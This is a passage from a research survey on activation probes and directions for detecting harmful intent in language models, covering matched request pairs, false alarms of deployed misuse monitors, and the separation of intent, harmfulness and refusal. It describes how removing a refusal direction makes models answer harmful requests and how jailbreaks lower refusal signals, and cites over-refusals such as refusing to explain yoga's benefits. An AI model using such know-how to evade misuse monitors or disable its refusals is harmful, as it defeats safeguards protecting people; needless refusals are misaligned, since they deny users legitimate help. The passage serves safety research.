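Schwarz applied all four measures to 450 matched pairs in the Entanglement Wall study of July 2026. The pairs form four separate cohorts, named after their sizes: Twin-70, Twin-120, Twin-217 and Twin-43. Twin-70 is the main one, and Schwarz used the others to check whether its results held up elsewhere. Language models drafted the requests, and he reviewed and labelled every candidate by hand. He reviewed two candidates for each place in Twin-70, initially without seeing which request had been written as the harmful one. Twin-70 has seven pairs in each of ten categories, and each request is 20 to 38 words long.

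In each pair, the harmful request is for something that would materially help someone do harm, and the other is for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis, content moderation or defence. For example, one user might want to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and another to analyse it after a break-in. The two requests therefore differ in both action and purpose, like the pairs in the earlier tracker example that share only a topic. Even a perfect score on these pairs wouldn't show whether a probe had detected the user's intent or the kind of help the user wanted.

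Schwarz first trained probes on ordinary, unmatched data. He took the difference in means between 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, adapting Llorente-Saguer's method of taking the maximum over tokens. He used another 100 requests from each dataset to choose the layer and set the threshold, which he placed so that 95% of those harmful requests scored above it. He then tested how well each probe separated 320 new AdvBench requests from the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Finally, he applied the same probes and thresholds to the matched pairs.

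He did this for five models, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that other people had altered to refuse less.

| Model | AUROC, unmatched data | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pair ranking | Harmful requests detected | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (altered) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (altered) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 94% | 81% |
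| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 94% | 69% |

On Llama, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of their 70 harmless partners, so it was hardly better than a filter that blocks everything. At the same thresholds, the probe blocked at most 3 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. A developer who tested the probe only on XSTest would have concluded that it almost never blocks a harmless request.

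Choosing a better threshold reduces the error but still leaves many requests misclassified. When Schwarz kept the probes and chose new thresholds on matched training pairs, the balanced error on held-out pairs was between 0.229 and 0.329, or 32 to 46 wrong decisions on the 140 requests in Twin-70. The main problem is the one in the three-pair example, where the scores of harmful requests on some topics overlap with those of harmless requests on others.

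To test how much the pairing matters, Schwarz swapped the harmless partners among pairs of the same category and recalculated pair ranking. It fell clearly in four of the five models, including Llama, where it dropped from 0.829 to 0.712, close to the pooled AUROC of 0.701. For Qwen 2.5 32B it fell from 0.929 to 0.880, which could just about be chance. A probe's scores are therefore usually more reliable for comparing two closely matched requests than two requests on separate subjects.

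The results were similar on the other three cohorts. AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the unmatched data, and the probes blocked between 47% and 100% of the harmless partners. On Twin-70, AUROC fell least for the two largest models, but a comparison of five models that differ in many other ways isn't enough to establish an effect of size.

Schwarz defined the "Wall" before running the evaluation. A probe shows it if four things are true, with allowance for sampling error:

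- its AUROC falls by more than 0.10 between the unmatched data and the pairs;
- it still ranks pairs better than chance;
- its balanced error exceeds 0.20 even with a new threshold;
- at the old threshold it misses too many harmful requests or blocks too many harmless ones.

The probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all four conditions. The evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed, because their balanced errors could plausibly have been as low as 0.171.

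The size of the wall depends a good deal on how the probe is fitted, although the name suggests an obstacle inside the models. Schwarz fitted three other kinds of classifier to the same activations from the unmatched data, including logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. With thresholds set by the same rule, these classifiers failed in the opposite way, blocking at most 21% of the harmless partners but detecting only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. With logistic regression and new thresholds, the balanced error fell below 0.20 for four of the five models.

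Length may also have contributed. XSTest consists mostly of short questions, while the requests in Twin-70 have at least 20 words, and taking the maximum over more tokens can raise every score. Schwarz found that, for all five models, most harmless requests in Twin-70 scored higher than most safe prompts in XSTest. The dangerous topics probably explain some of that difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of topic from that of length.

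The model may distinguish the requests much better than a probe does. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs and asked which would do more harm if fulfilled. He asked in both orders, and the model answered correctly 97.7% of the time. The probe ranked the harmful request above the other in 87.4% of the same pairs. Seeing both requests at once gave the model an advantage, but its answers suggest that the probe missed information the model could use.

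### Training on the pairs themselves

Probes do much better when trained on matched pairs. Schwarz trained logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers on Twin-70, following the procedure above and using the activation at the last token of the request. Across the three language models he tested, the probes' AUROCs on held-out pairs ranged from 0.980 to 0.995. Probes trained on Twin-70 also had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on Twin-120 and Twin-217, so they hadn't just memorised the requests in one collection.

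The harmful and harmless partners were therefore separable in the activations, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had learned a poor way to separate them. Those probes could tell harmful from harmless requests in their training data by topic alone, which doesn't work on matched pairs.

A good ranking doesn't require matched labels. Schwarz also used a whitened mean difference, which rescales the activations before comparing the two groups' averages. This gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot for other reasons, such as topic. In the three-pair example, it would shrink the gaps between topics relative to the gap within each pair. He fitted the method to 3,008 requests from a separate collection, which covered 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories but contained no matched labels from the Twin cohorts. On Twin-70, it reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked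 every pair correctly in all three models.

A fixed threshold was still a problem. Schwarz chose one for each model on another part of the separate collection, where it detected 95% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1 of 479 harmless ones. On Twin-70, the same thresholds detected 94% to 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 16% to 26% of their harmless partners. On the other cohorts, they blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless partners, but detection fell to between 81% and 91%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz picked this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. The training data, prompt format and pooling also differed from those of the first probes, so whitening may not account for all of the improvement.

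The text-only baselines are the reason not to conclude yet that the activations represent what the user is trying to do, even though these results look like good evidence for it.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on Twin-70 | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | Unmatched | 0.701–0.860 | 0.229–0.329 |
| Logistic regression on activations | Unmatched | 0.799–0.893 | 0.164–0.300 |
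| Words and word pairs | Unmatched | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| Short character sequences | Unmatched | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| Whitened mean difference on activations | Separate collection | 0.945–0.974 | 0.071–0.093 |
| Three kinds of probe on activations | Matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.036–0.114 |
| Words and word pairs | Matched pairs | 0.955 | 0.121 |
| Short character sequences | Matched pairs | 0.954 | 0.157 |
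| Text embeddings from a small separate model | Matched pairs | 0.908 | 0.200 |

A classifier trained on the pairs using only counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.955. Its inputs contained no information about word order beyond neighbouring pairs, and it started with no information about what any word means. A model computes its activations from the words of a request, and those activations preserve much of the information about the words. A probe could therefore score about the same on a model that represents the words but not the user's intent.

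The remaining 0.025 to 0.040 could reflect intent, but it could also reflect the language model's knowledge of what words mean. The probe could use that knowledge, while the word counter had only about 56 pairs to learn from in each round of training. Probes had the same advantage over text classifiers on XSTest.

Schwarz also tested whether activations add anything to a text classifier's prediction. Adding them changed the AUROC by between −0.002 and −0.005 in the three models, and all three confidence intervals included zero. The test is inconclusive because the pairs are so easy to tell apart by their wording that the text classifiers already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

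The verbal clues may have come from the instructions for writing the pairs. Harmless requests had to ask for analysis, moderation, research or defence, so words for those activities would tend to appear on the harmless side. Schwarz hasn't released the requests, because some contain sensitive instructions, so others can't check which words revealed the labels. He had a language model, GPT-5.6, compare the two requests in each pair. It classified them as sharing a topic in 92.9% of comparisons, but as having the same form of request in only 72.1%. Its labels for individual requests matched Schwarz's 94.2% of the time, and removing the pairs with contradictory labels hardly changed the results.

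Activations did better than text in one comparison, between classifiers trained on the unmatched data. On Twin-70, the classifiers that used text fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely above guessing, while the difference in means on activations stayed at 0.701 or higher. The activations must therefore carry some information about the distinction that a classifier can use without having seen the right words in training. That information could be about purpose, but it could also be about which words are related.

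An experimenter could test this using the earlier controls with held-out wording and the sentences about Ana and Ben. If a text classifier scores about 0.5 on such pairs and the probe's pair-ranking score is 0.9, wording is a much less likely explanation for the probe's success.

The test also needs enough pairs. With Twin-70, the 95% interval for Llama's pair ranking ran from 0.743 to 0.914, and smaller sets give even less precise estimates. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports an exploratory probe that reached an AUROC of 0.76 on 24 dual-use requests in three framings, but the result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model and so few requests.

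### Misuse probes in use

AI developers meet the same problem in practice, because people who defend computer systems ask about much the same things as people who attack them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe is a small neural network, with about 350,000 weights, that reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained it on about a million labelled "chunks", each a single request, action or explanation within a longer conversation.

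Their procedure resembles the one for matched pairs. They kept related conversations in the same part of the data and set the thresholds on a separate validation set, aiming to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations.

How often it raised a false alarm depended heavily on how close the harmless material was to real misuse:

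| Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% of sessions |
| Chunks from conversations with no harmful content | 0.80% of chunks |
| Benign questions about computer security | 5.73% of questions |
| Harmless chunks from conversations that also contain harmful ones | 21.0% of chunks |

The shares of sessions, chunks and questions flagged aren't strictly comparable, since a long session gives a probe many more chances to raise an alarm. Even so, the probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as entire coding sessions. The 21.0% figure probably overstates the false alarm rate, because a language model assigned the labels and many of the flagged chunks that Alfano and colleagues inspected seemed to be harmful after all.

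The security questions are the closest this evaluation comes to a same-topic test. They consist of 750 benign requests from a test for wrongful refusals and 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques. The probe's AUROC was 0.962, and it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests. But the two groups come from different parts of a benchmark and aren't matched in pairs, so their phrasing may differ in ways that help a classifier. The evaluation also compares the probe only with other probes and with language models that read the text, not with a simple word-count classifier. Kimi K3, one of those language models, caught 75.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.93% of the benign ones, so reading the activations gave no clear advantage over reading the text on these questions.

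Another of their experiments supports training on close contrasts. They trained pairs of probes that differed only in their labels: one had a label for each chunk, and the other had a single label for the whole conversation. They scored both with a version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 10%, where 0.5 again means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The probes with one label per conversation were slightly better at recognising which conversations contained harm, scoring 0.950 to 0.960 against 0.939 to 0.947. But they were much worse at finding the harmful chunks, scoring 0.596 to 0.654 against 0.843 to 0.900. A probe trained with a single label per conversation can fit its training data without distinguishing a harmful request from the harmless ones around it, much as a probe trained on unmatched data can fit it by topic alone.

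*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) also separates easy harmless material from difficult harmless material. It tests probes for cyber misuse on ordinary user traffic, which they should not flag, and on "hard negatives", which are harmless examples written by experts to resemble harmful ones. Reporting the two results separately matters because a single average would depend mostly on how much easy traffic it included.

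Alfano and colleagues note that probes tend to be less accurate than language models that read the conversation, so developers often use such a model as a second stage. They give Google's probes and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) as examples. False alarms do less harm when there is a second stage, which matters because misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 security questions are harmful, and that a probe performs as Reflection AI's did on the benchmark. It would catch 79 of the harmful questions and flag about 5,700 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If every alarm led to a refusal, thousands of people with harmless questions would be turned away. If an alarm only sent the question to a slower and more careful classifier, most of those people would never notice.

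## Computing one intent direction from many pairs

The difference in means measures the direction in which activations move when the purpose changes, whereas a linear probe's weights can point in any direction that separates the requests. Computing the difference in means from matched pairs might therefore give a general intent direction, along which activations shift whenever the expressed intent becomes harmful, regardless of topic.

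### What subtraction cancels

The activation of a request can be written as a sum:

x = m + t + w + i + c

Here m is the average over all requests, t is the shift due to the topic, w is the shift due to the wording, and i is the shift due to the expressed intent. The last term, c, is the interaction, a shift specific to a particular combination of topic and intent. Including c makes the equation true by definition, because c is whatever remains after the other terms are subtracted. The equation is informative about the model only if c is small.

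Subtracting the theft request about the GPS tracker from the surveillance request affects each term differently.

| Term | In the tracker pair | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| m | What all requests have in common | Cancels |
| t | Vehicle tracking | Cancels |
| w | "to see who she meets" against "in case someone steals it" | A difference remains, and it averages out over many pairs only if the phrasing varies |
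| i | Watching a spouse against protecting a car | The difference remains |
| c | Anything peculiar to bad intentions about tracking | A difference remains, and it shrinks when averaged over unrelated topics |

Averaging these differences over all pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Matching therefore helps only by controlling which requests are in the two groups.

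Suppose that topic vectors have length 10 and point in unrelated directions, while changing the intent moves the activation by a vector of length 1. A researcher collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on random topics. The average of 100 such topic vectors isn't zero but has a length of about 10/√100 = 1. The two groups have different leftovers, so the error in their difference is about

10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.4

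This is larger than the signal, so the computed direction would have a cosine of only about 0.58 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding more requests reduces the error in the estimated direction, but slowly. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference in means falls in proportion to 1/N as the size N of one group grows, so the error falls in proportion to 1/√N. Reducing the error to a tenth of the signal would take 20,000 requests per class.

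Collecting more data does not remove a systematic difference in topic between the harmful and harmless requests. If 55% of the harmful requests are about weapons and 45% about cooking, and the shares are reversed for the harmless ones, the topic error is a tenth of the distance between the two topic vectors. That distance is about 14, so the error is again about 1.4. Exact matching removes both kinds of error because each topic has the same share in both averages.

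In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic gap by computing directions for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single topic group. The ordinary mean-based direction then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic, and its score on a steering benchmark fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this required topic labels. Their own method suppresses variation that the classes share, as the whitened mean difference does, and it reached 0.543 without those labels.

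### What matching costs

Once the topic is removed, the remaining difference is small, so wording matters more. If wording differences are random and each request's wording vector has length 3, then 100 pairs leave an error of about 0.4, which is tolerable next to a signal of 1. But if most of the harmful requests contain "secretly" and none of the harmless ones do, averaging more pairs won't remove that word's vector. Xenos and colleagues also warn that contrasting pairs can leave systematic differences in style, format or length. If a control edit from the crossed design, such as changing "please" to "delight", produces an average difference as long as changing "please" to "annoy" does, then the length of the "annoy" difference is no evidence of intent.

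*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that topic-matched contrasts gave a difference about ten times smaller than unmatched ones, and that this smaller difference did not affect refusal. This seems to count against matching altogether.

We would expect the smaller size from the worked example if most of the unmatched difference came from topic. It doesn't show that the signal disappeared. Petrov also compared the directions with differences between prompts on the same subject that the model treated differently. The matched directions aligned with these differences by 60% on average, compared with 69% for the unmatched ones, so matching preserved much of the relevant information. The study used one model with two billion weights, and it matched requests to category averages rather than individual partners, which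 leaves more room for stray differences.

The lack of any effect on refusal is harder to interpret. A model may refuse a request partly because its topic sounds dangerous. Matching removes the topic's contribution because it is a confound when looking for intent. A matched direction could therefore have no effect on refusal and still distinguish between purposes.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a direction of roughly this kind, computed from "request twins", which are pairs of harmful and harmless requests that look similar on the surface. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores of harmful and harmless twins along this direction were five standard deviations apart, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.16. So Petrov's result is a reason to check a matched direction on new pairs, but only weak evidence that matching destroys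 the signal.

### Testing for a general direction

A more serious problem for the intent direction is that the interaction term may be large. Suppose that each topic has its own intent direction, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. No general direction exists, but averaging the directions from 11 topics still produces an arrow. Along that arrow, scaled to length 1, a harmful request on any of the 11 topics scores 1/√11, or about 0.3, higher than its partner. The arrow would pass a test on new pairs from those topics but fail on a twelfth topic, where both requests would get the same score.

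The main test is therefore to hold out whole topics:

1. Compute a direction for each topic from its own pairs.
2. Leave out one topic and average the directions of the others, giving each topic equal weight.
3. Measure pair ranking on the omitted topic.
4. Compare the result with a direction fitted to other pairs on that topic, and with a text-only baseline that also never saw it.
5. Repeat for every topic.

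If the general direction ranks 95% of the pairs correctly and the topic's own direction ranks 97%, the interaction hardly matters. If the figures are 60% and 97%, a direction can separate the intents within each topic, but no single direction separates them in every topic.

*They Infer What You Meant* shows how convincing such a test can be when the wording doesn't reveal the intent, although it held out phrasings instead of topics. A word-counting classifier did no better than chance at telling whether people sharing their work wanted recognition or criticism, while a probe on the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99. The probe's score rose with depth, whereas in a control that phrased the two purposes in obviously different ways, a probe was already perfect at an early layer. The experimenters also put an explicit instruction in both kinds of message so that the probe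 couldn't succeed just by detecting one.

Cosines between the topics' own directions give a second view, but sampling error lowers them. If two estimates share a true part of length 1 and have independent errors of length e, their expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + e²)

Two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.33 with an error of 1.4, and about 0.86 with an error of 0.4. A cosine between topics therefore means little until one has split each topic's pairs in half and compared the estimates from the two halves.

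A related measure is the effective rank, the smallest number of axes that account for a chosen share, often 95%, of the directions' combined squared length. Singular value decomposition finds these axes from a matrix of the directions for all topics. For two directions of length 1 with cosine r, the main axis accounts for (1 + r)/2. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.252 between the directions for two kinds of refused request, harmful and self-referential, so one axis would cover about 63% and the effective rank would be two. With a cosine of 0.9, one axis would cover 95% and the effective rank would be one, even though the directions are about 26 degrees apart.

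### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) applied this count to 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with ten harmful prompts and ten everyday Alpaca instructions. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data. The effective rank of the probes' weights at 95% was one in all but one layer.

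An effective rank of one means that the 55 probes found nearly the same direction, which suggests a general direction of harm, but other directions also work. When Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, the new probe was still about 87% accurate. Llorente-Saguer's refitted probes did much worse, but the deleted direction in that case was the difference in means, and deleting it removes most of what a linear probe can use.

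The common direction may reflect how Alpaca instructions differ from everything else, rather than harm, because each of the 55 probes contrasted its topic with Alpaca. Sharing a comparison group makes directions more similar even when the topics are unrelated. If three groups have unrelated averages, all equally far from the centre, subtracting one average from each of the other two gives differences with a cosine of 0.5. The cosine approaches 1 as the shared group moves further away. For 55 unrelated topics, one axis would account for 95% of the differences in means once the shared group was a little over four times as far from the topics' centre as the topics themselves.

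Two other results make this explanation more plausible. The combined probes averaged only 65% accuracy on new data, which consisted of school maths problems and harmful requests from HarmBench. The words that scored highest for both weapons and data theft included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "Talal", which have no obvious connection with either.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided a shared comparison group by writing 100 matched pairs for each of 11 categories. They also computed a general direction g of length 1 from pairs across all the categories. From each category's direction v they removed the part along g:

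r = v − (v · g)g

If harm shifted the activations in the same way in every category, r would contain only noise and leftover effects of wording. Park and colleagues added r to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding r for hate and adult content made all three models they tested answer yes far more often. For several other categories, r made little difference. The ranking of categories by r's effect was similar across the models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

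This suggests that the interaction term is substantial for some topics, and it shows that a direction computed from matched pairs can still have effects. It is weaker evidence about intent, because some of the pairs also change what the user asks for. In one pair, the first request is for a plan to grow illegal cannabis and the second is for a plan to grow tomatoes, so r could partly represent drugs.

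Park and colleagues also found that adding r at one layer usually increased the activation's alignment with the general direction g at later layers, even though r and g are at right angles at the layer where they added r. A low cosine between two directions at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model processes them separately.

### General and specific features

The directions so far all depend on labels that researchers supplied. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns directions without labels, by rebuilding each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

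x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a direction called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, most f values are zero. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

In 2025 Anthropic used a related kind of feature to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one another and to the model's next word. They started from a feature that was active for harmful requests in general and traced its connections backwards to features for specific harms, such as backdoors in software. The specific features responded mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones responded to many kinds of harmful chat requests. Features for refusal came further along in the graph. The researchers hypothesize that the model learns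 about separate harms during pretraining and that later training connects them to a general feature.

If that is right, activations early in this chain would need many topic-specific directions, and later ones might need only a few. But a request can be harmful without having a harmful purpose. Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, although nothing in the request suggests that the user wants to hurt anyone.

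Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division among features connected with refusal. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B were common to all seven categories of harm they compared, while others were specific to particular categories. They think the specific features represent harmful concepts such as violence or drugs, and the common ones are closer to refusal itself. A direction that works for every topic could therefore be a refusal direction.

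### Selecting features by contrast

The simplest way to look for an intent feature is to compare each feature's average strength on harmful and harmless requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this with 11,000 prompts and a small Llama model. It keeps the features whose averages differ by more than 0.1: 25 that are stronger on harmful prompts and 50 that are stronger on harmless ones. The threshold is meant to exclude features for general properties of language, but it can't exclude them if those properties differ between the two groups.

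Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025. One of the features that best separated harmful HarmBench prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because only the Alpaca prompts included questions. A feature for the topic can mislead in the same way. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a feature for infectious disease in Gemma 2 2B that can trigger a refusal. In a matched pair about the same disease, that feature should be about equally active in both requests, so a comparison within pairs would tend not to pick it out.

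Even with matched pairs, a search through many features can select some by chance. If a dictionary had 131,072 features and each were equally likely to be stronger on either request, about 128 would be expected to be stronger on the harmful request in all ten of ten pairs. With 20 pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Real features are inactive on most requests, so the actual numbers would be lower. Any selected feature still needs testing on new pairs and new topics.

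The intent direction also needs to be compared with examples that share its likely confounds. *REINS* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for refusal. It screens candidate refusal features against ordinary answers to neutral instructions and against unsafe answers, to exclude features that are active whenever an assistant is writing. For intent, the control edits and role swaps would be the equivalent comparisons.

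Another option is to learn features from the differences between the activations of paired texts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which represent each difference as changes in a few concepts. Subtracting the activations largely cancels the shared topic before training begins. A few hundred pairs would probably be too few to train one well.

So far, sparse features have been worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues found that no single feature could separate even their training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on new datasets, where a linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.999. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on the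 new datasets, so the reconstruction discarded relevant information, which is some evidence for the second explanation. However, the prompts weren't matched pairs, so the plain probe may also have used differences other than intent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) also found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, which could uncover flaws in the data about as well. Sparse autoencoder features are still convenient for inspecting an intent direction, because one can list the features that contribute most to it and read the texts that activate them. If a feature for question marks is near the top of the list, the pairs need rewriting.

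## Telling intent apart from harmfulness and refusal

A direction from matched pairs can distinguish malicious from benign requests on every topic and still not represent the user's intent. A malicious purpose usually makes a request more harmful and the model more likely to refuse, so the direction could represent the purpose, the harm or the model's upcoming refusal. So far researchers have mostly tried to separate harm from refusal, but their methods also suggest how to separate intent from both.

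### The original refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the best-known direction of this kind in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model they did the following:

1. They took 128 harmful instructions from four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca.
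2. At every layer, and at every template token after the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one.
3. They tried out each difference on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one whose removal best prevented refusals and whose addition best caused them, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

They then tested whether the chosen direction was necessary for refusal by removing it from every activation, at all layers and tokens, and giving the models 100 new harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health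 benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These tests show that the direction can control refusal, but they don't show what it represents. The third step selected directions by their effect on refusals, so it could have selected a direction that represents danger, and leads the model to refuse, as easily as one that represents refusal itself. The yoga reply fits both explanations. Gemma may have treated yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal and then produced the kind of reason that usually follows one.

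The training data can't settle the question because the two groups of instructions differ in almost everything:

| Property | Harmful instructions | Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Often crime, weapons or malware | Everyday tasks |
| Requested action | Usually dangerous | Usually safe |
| Expressed intent | Often malicious, at least by implication | Ordinary |
| Harmfulness | High | Low |
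| Usual reply | Refusal | Answer |

Suppose that harm shifts an activation by a vector h, that refusal shifts it by a vector f, and that nothing else matters. Subtracting the harmless instructions that the model accepts from the harmful ones that it refuses gives h + f, and no amount of further data of the same kind will split the sum. Harmful requests that the model accepts would make this possible:

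- accepted harmful − accepted harmless = h
- refused harmful − accepted harmful = f

### Requests that a model gets wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the models' mistakes to fill in the missing combinations. They sorted requests without jailbreak techniques into four classes, based on whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They worked with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

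Zhao and colleagues compared two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. The model has read the whole instruction by either point. But they had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

At each position and layer, they treated the refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless requests as two reference clusters. They then measured which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

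| Class | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model accepts | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

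They acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. A model might refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful. The request's activation at the last template token would then lie near the harmful cluster even if that token encoded harmfulness rather than refusal. Harmful requests also tend to resemble one another in subject and phrasing, whether or not the model refuses them, and this similarity alone could explain why they group together at the last instruction token.

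Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, they found that it was about 84 degrees from the refusal direction (a cosine of about 0.1). The angle alone is weak evidence that the two directions represent different concepts, because they come from different tokens, and Llorente-Saguer found 73 degrees between two readings of a single distinction. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish them either, because adding either direction to harmless requests makes the models refuse.

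### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a judgement of harm and a refusal would call for different words. In their reply inversion task, the prompt describes what the user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word that is typical of refusals. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

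| What the user wants to make | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| A cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

If the two directions represented the same thing, adding either should have moved the answer the same way. For the cake, adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which might only mean that the change was too weak to matter. But for the bomb, adding it changed the answer from "Certainly" to the wrong one, which rules out that explanation. A direction that represented danger should have kept the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to favour the words models use to refuse.

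A reader of the online summary objected that "No" isn't a real refusal here, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. On this view, the experiment might show that the refusal direction fails to cause refusal. Zhao replied that the "refusal rate" in this task is just the rate at which the model answers "No". The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words with the sense of a refusal, and those words depend on the context. Without the instruction to choose between two words, Zhao expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

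The objection limits what the task shows about the refusal direction, which may be closer to a preference for particular words than to a decision not to help. It weakens the claim about harmfulness less. On ordinary requests the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so it doesn't favour agreement in general, and it is less likely that it merely favours "Certainly" in this task. Replacing the two words with the letters A and B, and swapping the letters' meanings in half the prompts, would remove most of the remaining doubt.

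Some jailbreak prompts also lower a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its harmfulness signal. The detector they built from that signal correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse when its harmfulness signal is high.

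### Why harmfulness is not intent

The question in the inversion task is about what could happen rather than what the user wants. "Certainly" would be the right answer for the bleach and ammonia advertisement that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write, even though the user showed no wish to hurt anyone. So a harmfulness direction should respond to that request, but an intent direction shouldn't.

The data behind the harmfulness direction also mix intent with harmfulness. People who ask for a bomb and people who ask for a cake tend to differ in purpose as well as in the danger of what they ask for. In the notation used above, h is itself a sum, with one part for the requested action, another for the expressed intent and probably another for the topic. Sorting requests by whether the model refuses them can't separate these parts.

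Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This may be because harmfulness directions partly represent particular dangers, such as poison or fraud. They could also partly represent intent, since a model could represent malicious purposes differently for each topic.

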